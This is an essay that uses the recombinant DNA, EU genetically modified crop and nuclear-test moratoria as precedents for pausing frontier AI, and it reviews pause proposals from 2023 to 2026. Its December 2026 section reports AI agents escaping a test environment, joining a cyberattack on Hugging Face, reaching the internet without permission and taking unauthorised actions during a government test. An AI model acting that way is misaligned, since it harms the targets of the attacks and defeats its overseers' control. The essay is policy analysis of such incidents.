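# Technology moratoria as precedents for pausing frontier AI development

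## What a moratorium is and what has been proposed for AI

A moratorium is a voluntary or imposed halt to an activity, meant to be temporary. In science and technology, the usual reason is that nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write rules for them. In 1974 and 1975, biologists held off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments could make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the nuclear powers of the day, stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of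 AI companies have proposed halting or slowing work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The earlier halts are the nearest thing to evidence about how a halt or slowdown in AI might turn out.

A moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity. A ban, by contrast, has no planned end, a licence requirement lets anyone who meets the conditions continue, and a slowdown lets everybody keep working at a lower rate. In the AI debate, a pause means a stop to training models beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, while pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A moratorium does not require a law. When authorities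 stop acting on applications, as they did in Europe with genetically modified crops, the result is a de facto moratorium, which can last for years without any legal text to repeal.

Many moratoria rest on the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proven the harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that stronger versions forbid everything, including the precaution itself, because halting a technology also carries dangers.

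Halts differ in five ways: what stops, who has to comply, how compliance is checked (which arms controllers call verification), what people do with the time, and what event, date or finding ends the halt (the exit condition). These features affect one another. A halt within a single laboratory can rely on trust, but a halt between rival states cannot. A halt that sets no task for the time only postpones the danger.

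### The proposals of 2023 and 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter listed gain-of-function research among its precedents.

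The proposed pause left a lot open. There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had declined to publish how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so an outsider could not have said which training runs exceeded the limit. The signatories asked for verification without naming anyone to do it. The pause could also end after six months even if the protocols did not yet exist.

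No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not then training GPT-5, and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of superhuman AI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *Time*, a week after the letter appeared, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his plan, which is far more detailed than the letter's, states would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train models, set a ceiling on the computing power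 anyone may use for a training run, and lower that ceiling as algorithms improve. They would also track sales of such chips and, in the last resort, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These measures address enforcement, but few governments would contemplate them. Yudkowsky called the halt a moratorium, but it is close to a ban because it has no end date and he did not define a finding that would end it.

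In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, AI that would outperform all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. These two exit conditions make the proposal a moratorium, although the statement calls it a prohibition. Bengio signed again, and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how anyone would distinguish a superintelligence project from an ordinary large training run before it finished.

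Two campaign groups have held street protests calling for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful systems. StopAI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities.

American public support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, compared a ban with two alternatives. The option headed "Ban" amounts to a moratorium, since it would make building "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" illegal "for the time being", and companies could build them only "after more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe". Voters preferred this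 ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models, to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners for a halt and companies that favor rules instead can therefore both truthfully cite majority support.

### The position in December 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They wrote that the companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance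 tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement did not commit its signatories to slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Accidents influenced the companies more than the statement had. In July thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan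 that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Later events at OpenAI lend his complaint some support. The company had spent its two weeks on security and monitoring, and on 18 August it announced a list of improvements. On 20 September an agent being tested on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company stopped training its most advanced models again. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, that is, deliberate attempts to defeat its own controls. OpenAI alone had decided when the July pause had achieved its purpose, and the next escape came about a month after it announced the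 improvements.

Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The US government was unlikely to impose a pause itself. President Trump agreed that week with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

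Amodei set out his own plan the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two things had changed his mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same; he wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

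- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are his precedent.
- Companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stands in the way, agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

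Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and they have since begun work.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and he thinks the 2023 proposal for a halt made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so he compared studying those dangers in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and that an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

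This is a good argument about one use of the time. Alignment researchers would probably have learned little about swarms of agents from six months without a model larger than GPT-4. But the 2023 signatories also wanted shared safety protocols, outside auditors and institutions capable of oversight, and none of those had to wait for a model that could hack. The world still lacks the tools to pace development, according to the July 2026 statement. It would have been reasonable to start building them in 2023.

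On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a federal law that would include a power for the government to block models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards, which in the terms used here is closer to a licence requirement than to a moratorium. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. One commenter on that post asked how anybody could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, when the company refines models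 it has already pretrained. Another replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a sham, which may be true but is weak verification.

Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei suggested that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like the waiting period, these limits would allow training to continue, though only below the capability ceiling.

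Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Anthropic had been more specific about feasibility in June, when it said that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, as CNA reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

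The AI Futures Project responded the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but proposed a different order of steps. Lifland argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, development should resume only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allows.

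Lifland also used the group's own model of AI progress to estimate how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. The six-week delay, with other research continuing, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it through the whole period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait that took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model that nobody can check against a past case. The ordering of the estimates seems more trustworthy than the figures, so the safer conclusion is that delaying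 one stage of training gains little time while the research around it continues.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is when measured, as he does, by how much it sets back a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. Lifland instead considers how much safety work the world could do in the time gained.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and in his September essay he treats an extra year or two as enough to make a large difference. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low takes many years of slowdown. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown of many years would require an agreement with China. Even a year or two would put that lead at risk unless something held China back,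 and Amodei relies on export controls for that. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, accepts this part of the case in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But he objects to the premise that careful operation will make the risks small, which he says Amodei asserts without arguing for it.

Judged by the five questions, the halts that companies have carried out have definite tasks, but each binds only one company and depends largely on that company's word. The proposals that would bind everyone are mostly vague about how compliance would be checked.

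| Halt or proposal | What stops | Who must comply | How anyone checks | Use of the time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | No stated method | Shared safety protocols | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs | All states and companies | Chip tracking, backed by force | Work on alignment | No stated condition |
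| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | OpenAI | Its own reports | Repair and testing of controls | Its own finding that the repair works |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | Its own statement | Security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |
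| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | The US first, then China by agreement | Left to the negotiations | Talks with China | A slowdown deal, or the failure of talks |

### What past restraint can show

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argued in 2022 that history contains more cases of restraint than people expect when they assume nobody can hold back a technology as valuable as AI. States began or considered about three dozen nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb was never built.

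Maas thinks that historians and the public undercount such cases, for lasting reasons. People remember new weapons and collapsed treaties better than machines that nobody built, which become footnotes or leave no public record. When a case surfaces, people tend to explain it away by saying that the technology would never have worked.

He does not claim that this makes restraint on AI likely, or even wise. Some of the technologies on his list were abandoned because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, so they are not precedents for stopping out of caution. States and companies have held back more easily when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public recoiled from it. The first two conditions do not hold for AI, because several companies are developing it and they earn money from every intermediate model.

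The recombinant DNA, crop, virus and nuclear-test halts are well documented because they happened. They can show how a halt worked, who complied and what ended it, but four chosen cases cannot give a success rate. That would also require counting the halts that people asked for and never got, such as the one proposed in the 2023 open letter.

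## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

The recombinant DNA moratorium grew out of a graduate student's research project. In 1971 Janet Mertz was working at Stanford University for the biochemist Paul Berg, who wanted to join genes from a monkey virus, SV40, to bacterial genes to study how genes work in mammals. Mertz proposed instead to put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that would copy them in enormous numbers. That June she described the plan in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. Her teacher there, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he telephoned Berg to object.

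Berg at first thought the complaint outrageous, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. After talking to friends and colleagues, he could not convince himself that the experiment carried no risk. He would have accepted a danger to himself, but not to the people who worked around him. By the end of 1971 he had shelved the experiment.

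Berg's restraint could not hold others back for long. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague showed that a newly isolated enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that any two pieces it has cut will join. The work had previously needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought a bright high school student might now do it. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of the scientists then requesting plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

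### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee published its letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two classes of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
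- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

Because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, the signatories urged scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to stop such work. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee at once. It would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early in 1975. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than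 demonstrated risk".

The committee deliberately kept its request narrow, partly to improve the chance that other scientists would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most molecular biology could continue. But a word was missing from the version in *Nature*, which made it look as if the committee had banned the long-standing research of Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist. He complained in the next issue that the Americans had been pompous.

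The committee did not say how anyone would check compliance. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everybody observed the halt, even though many scientists disliked it. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, had co-chaired the New Hampshire meeting and helped organise the conference that ended the halt, so this is the organisers' own assessment. Grace also calls compliance universal but relies on Berg's accounts. Nobody enforced the halt, and neither work describes an inspection.

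There are still reasons to think that violations were rare. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. Fredrickson (1991) also points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists are rewarded with credit for their discoveries, which they get only by publishing. A biologist who broke the moratorium could not have published the work without revealing the violation. But someone could have done the work secretly and avoided exposure by withholding the result until the moratorium ended.

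Fredrickson reports in a footnote that Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, had hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes, which NIH agreed to share with outside researchers who signed a memorandum on precautions. A number of those researchers did not keep to it. Members of the same profession thus broke a written promise about similar material at about the same time, which is a reason to treat "universal" with some caution.

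### What the Asilomar conference decided

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants, roughly 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

Fredrickson describes a quarrelsome few days. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the halt lifted without the detailed restrictions proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for "biological containment", meaning the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, a group of lawyers explained what would happen if somebody fell ill, and one suggested that the US secretary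 of labor might end up with authority over the rules. The scientists became more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement, including Watson and also Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

The central rule was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. In the table, a "vector" is the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA into a host.

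| Estimated risk | Main laboratory precautions | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
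| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

A biologist who wanted to copy random fragments of a monkey's DNA in *E. coli* had to use a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because warm-blooded animals, and primates above all, seemed the most likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The biologist had to keep each copied fragment under those conditions until its contents were fully known. If it turned out to be a gene with a known, non-toxic function, work on the purified gene could move to a low-risk laboratory with an ordinary vector. The same experiment with frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory, with the safest host available, unless the frog made a known toxin or carried a known virus.

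The Asilomar rules were stricter on the monkey experiment than the moratorium they replaced. The 1974 letter had only asked scientists to think carefully about experiments with animal DNA. The new rule required a weakened host, which researchers were still developing. Watson later recalled that his laboratory's experiments waited a couple of years. The usual dates for the halt, July 1974 to February 1975, fit the wider field but understate the delay for some of the most interesting work.

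Some experiments remained off limits. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

### From conference to rules

The NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. When the committee weakened some of the safety measures in a draft, 48 biologists petitioned NIH in protest, and the committee revised the draft. NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). They bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, who could lose their funding for violations. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the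 guidelines, though they apparently followed them.

The rules loosened as evidence accumulated, though slowly at first. In 1977 a meeting of specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines as director of NIH, dates the first real relaxation to the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

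Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did not want to leave the matter to NIH. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

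The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research plus a few neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected that plan because he expected it to produce antagonism. He appointed ordinary residents instead, and they recommended letting the research go ahead under extra rules. Early in 1977 the council agreed and passed an ordinance allowing it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci's amendment to ban the research failed and that he then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous. The ordinance required institutions to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a city biohazards committee.

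Cambridge Day calls this the first local ordinance of its kind in the United States and credits the debate with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom. That may give the debate too much credit, but the ordinance plainly did not drive the industry away. After half a year to study the question, laypeople reached roughly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar and turned it into law. They did not try to stop the science, though many researchers had feared they would.

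### Did scientists govern themselves well?

Asilomar has become shorthand for responsible self-regulation. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. But that safety record would look the same whether the precautions had worked or there had been little to guard against.

Later history suggests that the original risk was small. When the rules loosened, the experiments spread to far more laboratories and still caused no known harm. The safeguards were also weaker than their designers believed. Grace reports that the geneticist George Church and colleagues retested *E. coli* disabled by the method biologists used after Asilomar, and found that it could survive on the contents of burst wild bacteria. If the organisms had been dangerous, some might have escaped and survived. This evidence does not cover the pathogens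 and toxins that stayed under tight control.

The halt was still reasonable, because it delayed a narrow set of experiments by only a few months so that scientists could find out more about the risks. Berg told Grace that the committee's members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. He wavered after the public controversy dragged on, telling a television interviewer in March 1977 that the decision had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to make it again, according to Distillations.

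The case cannot show whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the danger had looked serious. Grace doubts they would have, because many of them wanted to get back to work and to keep regulators out, and some thought nobody should ever restrict science. Berg noticed that colleagues readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted he would probably have found a reason not to worry if his own research had needed the technique.

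Outside pressure produced much of the restraint that people now attribute to scientists' self-government. Brenner warned the conference that inaction would bring legislation. The lawyers frightened the participants with the prospect of liability, and NIH could withdraw grants. The scientists wrote good rules quickly, but they did so under the threat that others would impose worse ones.

The historian Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), criticised the conference for judging only the experiments its participants wanted to do. Commercial uses and misuse got little attention. Berg had invited people who stood to gain from the research, but few public health experts and no one to speak for the environment. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Science for the People,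 a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out ethics because time was short, the applications were speculative, and the safety of laboratory workers and the public was more urgent. Baltimore has added that scientists had no special authority to answer moral questions for everybody else. He and Berg both think the conference reached agreement only because it kept to questions that scientists could answer.

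This is a fair defence of postponing human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but it is less convincing on weapons. One of the conference's working groups thought that military use might be the greatest hazard and called for a treaty to ban it. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one of them told the closing session that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens. An agreement among scientists about laboratory safety could not have prevented that, as the organisers knew. Still, the best-known success in restraining a technology did not cover the people most likely to misuse it.

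### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the 2023 open letter, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to a meeting at the same conference centre. They produced 23 voluntary principles for AI research, ethics and long-term risk, which thousands of people have since signed.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the organisers, who used the same venue as in 1975, also repeated that meeting's weaknesses. Blue and Hogan say the process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority), excluded the public and strengthened the industry's hold over its own regulation. They cite the scholar Ben Hurlbut's objection that the Asilomar model lets the developers of a technology decide which dangers count, while the public can only react. They also describe a meeting in 2000 at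 which many of the original organisers joined philosophers, lawyers and officials to reconsider the model. The participants concluded that it no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had grown too strong.

The charge of protecting industry fits the 2017 principles better than the institute's 2023 letter, which asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. Blue and Hogan's complaint of vagueness is better supported. One principle, for example, calls for "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers without defining the word. The 1975 statement specified which experiments biologists should put off and which cabinet to use for the rest, and a funding agency made those instructions compulsory almost immediately. The AI principles stopped no experiments, and no funder required researchers to follow them.

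### What carries over to AI companies

A common explanation for the moratorium's success is that the field was small in 1975. The astronomer Martin Rees, who writes on technological risk, suspects that this made a voluntary consensus easier. Judged only by the number of organisations that would have to agree, though, a pause should be easier in AI. The participants at Asilomar came from dozens of universities, institutes and companies, and the technique was cheap enough to spread to many more. In 2026 only a few American companies and their Chinese rivals train frontier models, and they need huge data centres to do so.

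The incentives for a pause are much worse in frontier AI. NIH paid for most of the research the biologists wanted to do, so it could bind most of the field by making the conference's advice a condition of its grants. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and they mostly reward speed. No existing funder has NIH's leverage, and a government that wanted it would have to create it by law.

Recombinant DNA had no practical application in 1975. The drug company Eli Lilly sent people to Asilomar because it hoped to make insulin with the technique, but human trials of that insulin did not begin until 1980. A pause in AI development would require companies to stop improving products they already sell. Berg advises scientists worried about their own research to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive, but in AI those interests are already present.

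Commercial interests can support safety rules. Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more carefully than many universities did, and Berg thought they feared that their neighbours would otherwise shut them down. They could afford good laboratories, and the rules let them stay in business. AI companies might accept costly safety standards for the same reasons. A halt would be harder for them to accept, because it would stop the business that pays for the standards.

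The biologists also had less to lose by waiting than AI companies do. Mertz had to find another project and Watson lost a couple of years, but most researchers could turn to other experiments, and their rivals were waiting too. An AI company that stops alone can lose customers and its technical lead, which is why Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 counted as a concession. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, calls this a collective action problem because nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Berg's committee solved a mild version of it with a letter. If an AI halt covered only a few well-defined kinds of training or research, companies might lose little enough for a similar approach to work, but most proposals for a pause would stop their main work.

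Even a norm that is easy to follow fails if one person is determined to break it. In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and others held an Asilomar-style meeting on human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that descendants inherit, and strongly discouraged its use in patients. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but nobody could undo the edits.

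## Halts among competing states: genetically modified crops and nuclear tests

Nobody has the power over governments that NIH had over the biologists it funded. An international pause in AI would therefore more closely resemble two halts among states, the European Union's on approving genetically modified (GM) crops and the nuclear powers' on testing weapons. The EU's halt ended with new rules, while the nuclear powers ended theirs with a rapid series of tests.

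### How European approvals stopped without a law

Under Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to the authorities of one member state. If those authorities were satisfied, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent the file to the other governments, and a single objection moved the decision to the EU level. A committee of national officials then voted, and if they did not approve the crop, government ministers voted in the Council. Approval at either stage required a qualified majority of 62 out of 87 votes, with larger countries holding more votes.

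The EU had last approved a GM crop in April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). Its environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 to rewrite the directive, after the public had lost much of its trust in regulators over mad cow disease and other food scares. The ministers rejected French and Greek calls for a formal moratorium, but Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to suspend all new authorisations until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together the five governments held 30 votes, four more than they needed to block a majority.

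Seven other countries, including Germany and Spain, signed a separate declaration, also printed in eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). They said they would not authorise any GM product without proof that it was harmless to people and the environment. Legislators could meet the other declaration's demand for labelling and tracing rules, but nobody can prove the complete absence of harm, so a halt that depended on such proof might never have ended. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that the German minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters the result would be a de facto moratorium, though legally they could not call it one.

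A blocking minority could not veto an approval, because the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal if ministers failed to decide within three months. But the Commission was reluctant to force crops on a hostile public against the declared will of five governments, so it largely stopped bringing applications to a vote. The halt needed no inspectors to check compliance because it consisted of officials not signing consents. Products with older approvals stayed on the market, including the herbicide-tolerant soya that European farmers imported as animal feed.

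### What the time produced

A new directive in 2001 made companies assess indirect and delayed effects, monitor their crops after sale, and apply to renew their approvals after ten years. Two regulations in 2003 gave safety assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority and required labels on food when more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from an approved GM crop. Each business in the supply chain also had to pass on a code identifying the GM organism and keep the records for five years.

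The labelling and tracing rules took full effect in April 2004. On 19 May the Commission approved imports of Bt11, a GM sweetcorn, which ended the halt about two years after the date EU officials had given European Voice (1999).

The governments never agreed to end the moratorium. Ministers deadlocked over Bt11, and the Commission approved it using the default power it had held all along. The new rules made that decision easier to defend politically, but they did not win over the opponents. In June 2005 ministers rejected a Commission proposal to lift national bans on crops that the EU had already approved (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Environment Council*, 2005). So the 1999 exit condition worked in that legislators met it and approvals resumed, but the underlying dispute was no closer to a settlement.

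### The trade dispute

The United States, Canada and Argentina, all exporters of GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the summary in WTO (2006). The panel called the moratorium general because it covered every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. According to InforMEA, a portal on environmental law, the panel held the five governments, the Commission or both responsible.

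The ruling of September 2006 was narrow. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", which breaches the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found a similar breach for 24 of 27 individual products but rejected the other claims about the moratorium, including the claim that the EU had needed a risk assessment to justify it. In the panel's view, the EU had decided only to postpone its decisions, not to ban anything.

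The national bans fared worse before the panel, which found that none of the six governments had based its bans on particular crops on a proper risk assessment. The agreement allows provisional measures where scientific evidence is insufficient, but the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops.

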